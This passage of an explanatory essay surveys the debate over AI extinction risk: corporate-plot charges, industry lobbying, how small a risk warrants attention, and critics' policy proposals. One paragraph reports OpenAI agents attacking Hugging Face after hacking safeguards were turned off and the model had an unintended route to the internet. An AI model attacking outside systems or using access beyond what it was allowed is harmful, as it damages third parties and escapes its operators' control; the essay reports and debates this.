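In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) responds to all of these charges, first by arguing that experts outside the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics without company ties, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, and 72% wanted safety research to get higher priority. Some people have also risked their own money to issue warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI shares in 2024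 by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise the company. By contrast, Yann LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, isn't worried.

Alexander adds that the executives held these views before they had anything to sell. In October 2013, Amodei was debating how to prevent a superintelligence from destroying humanity. He didn't work in the technology industry then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Alexander also thinks such a plot would be incredibly stupid, since tobacco companies, for example, didn't sell cigarettes by exaggerating the risk of cancer.

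This is strong evidence that the companies didn't invent the fear as a sales pitch, though they may still use it to their advantage. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei means what he says, but argues that all his proposals would benefit Anthropic and that he would revise any that got in its way. Amodei wants the government to make his rivals adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has.

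Karpf also asks who will pay the outside evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at about $400,000 a year. An evaluator who earns a fifth of that and works alongside people doing similar work will eventually apply for a job there. If the industry's own funders pay her a comparable salary, she is hardly independent. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. He wants the government to enforce the rules, and agrees with Lina Khan, the former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies liable.

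Companies' lobbying is better evidence of what they want than their public statements. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic risk. In 2025 Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a political fund with more than $100 million, which went on to campaign against the New York legislator who had sponsored that state's law on catastrophic risk. This opposition is evidence against the claim that fear of extinction is a plot to get regulation. Anthropic fits the charge better because it supported SB 53, which mostly requires things it was already doing. But the law's strictest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so they don't fall on the small competitors that regulatory capture is supposed to harm.

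Ball's strongest point is about blame. Reporters said that the OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack had "gone rogue", but the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell has pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Ball thinks that people who describe agents as though they were a virus or a serial killer excuse the company. He is right that OpenAI was responsible. But people who fear more powerful agents are worried about this kind of incident, in which an agent attacks another company because somebody accidentally gave it internet access, and they have good reason to want OpenAI held responsible too.

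Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the industry has set the terms of the debate by encouraging the belief that only its geniuses understand the technology. Journalists do often fail to question researchers' estimates. When Hinton told the BBC that a risk above 10% was "not unreasonable", the interviewer said only "Wow." Harder questions would be an improvement, but they would have to be about whether AI could kill everyone, and Ball considers that discussion a distraction.

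### How small a chance deserves attention

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, thinks that *Nature*'s editors missed a basic rule of risk management, which he calls "big bang, low bar". The worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing seven people, NASA's managers aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers thought the real chance was about one in 100. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets' seals, warned against launching in the cold, but their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected to a delay.

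For AI, Price suggests a stricter standard from airlines, which have roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. A one in ten million chance of killing 8 billion people means 800 expected deaths, and a 10% chance means 800 million. Price therefore wants *Nature*'s editors to be extremely sure there is no danger before they tell people to stop talking about it. He doesn't see how they could be, since leading scientists in the field disagree with them.

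Richards and colleagues reject this kind of reasoning as a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If a large enough disaster outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is, nobody can set priorities. They mention that asteroids could wipe out humanity, but preventing a strike receives little money because one is improbable.

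Price anticipates the objection and replies that the probabilities in the AI debate are far from tiny. The asteroid example also supports his argument more than it supports that of Richards and colleagues. Astronomers have already found more than 90% of the nearby asteroids over a kilometre wide, and none of these is due to hit the Earth in the next century. People can spend little on asteroids now partly because astronomers did this search, and nobody has done anything comparable for AI.

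This rule is a good answer to anyone who wants to end the discussion, but a government can't use it to decide how to divide its time. Price wants people to work on both kinds of risk, and accepts that limited time and money will force them to make choices.

The quarrel over distraction therefore depends largely on how likely extinction is. If newspapers were full of warnings that demons were possessing the police, a campaigner against police corruption would rightly call them a distraction, because there are no demons. Gebru, who says that "magical machine gods don't exist", sees talk of superintelligence the same way. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction will see headlines about superintelligence as overdue, and counting those headlines can't settle who is right.

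### What the critics want instead

The critics' own proposals are less exotic than a treaty or a ban on superintelligence, and governments have adopted a fair number of them, at least on paper:

| What critics want | What governments have done | Would it reduce catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | New York City has required yearly bias audits of hiring software since 2023 | Not for hiring software, but it would if auditors also examined frontier models |
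| Liability for harm | American courts and agencies apply existing law; the European Commission dropped a proposed AI liability law in 2025 | Somewhat, because developers would pay for smaller disasters |
| Limits on particular uses | The European Union has banned social scoring and, in most cases, emotion recognition at work since February 2025 | Hardly, except for limits on AI in weapons |
| Reports of serious incidents, and protection for whistleblowers | California requires both for frontier developers under SB 53 | Yes |
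| Better pay and conditions for the people who label training data | Very little | No |

Passing a law may not do much. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers after New York's audit rule took effect and found that only 18 had published an audit. Employers can decide for themselves whether the rule applies to their software, so a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke it. Colorado postponed its law against discrimination. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit, by up to 16 months.

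Existing law has sometimes worked better. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition, because its system had falsely identified customers as shoplifters. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion for downloading pirated copies of their books. That is much more than any company has paid for violating a rule about catastrophic risk. It supports Gebru's view that companies have good reason to fear ordinary liability.

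Brauner and Chan (2023) argue in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that addressing AI's current problems could also help to prevent extinction. This is clearest for audits, incident reports and liability. A regulator that already had the staff and legal power to examine chatbots for bias could much more easily examine them for hacking ability. And if OpenAI had to pay for any damage its agents did to Hugging Face, it would have a reason to secure its next test, whether the attack was an ordinary break-in or an early sign of something worse.

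Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor offer the most developed alternative to restricting powerful AI. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they predict that AI will change society over decades, much as electricity did, and they want to make society more resilient. They want governments to fund research on AI's risks, require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers, and help defenders use AI, for example to find software flaws before attackers do. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few companies because this would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on those companies' security.

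Almost all of these measures would be useful whoever is right about extinction. SB 53 already requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers, although its supporters wanted these provisions mainly because of catastrophic risk. But resilience takes time to build, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect to have decades. If AI models began to build much better successors within months, people would have little chance to learn from one accident before the next.

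In some cases the two sides want opposite things. Richards and colleagues point out that limits on releasing models openly make sense if you fear an AI that nobody can control, but may also strengthen monopolies and make models harder for outsiders to study. Other policies address only one side's concerns, since a research halt wouldn't help someone arrested because of a bad facial match, and a ban on facial recognition wouldn't slow a training run. A moratorium on new data centers is a rare measure that appeals to both sides, and Bernie Sanders argued for one on both grounds when he proposed it in March 2026.
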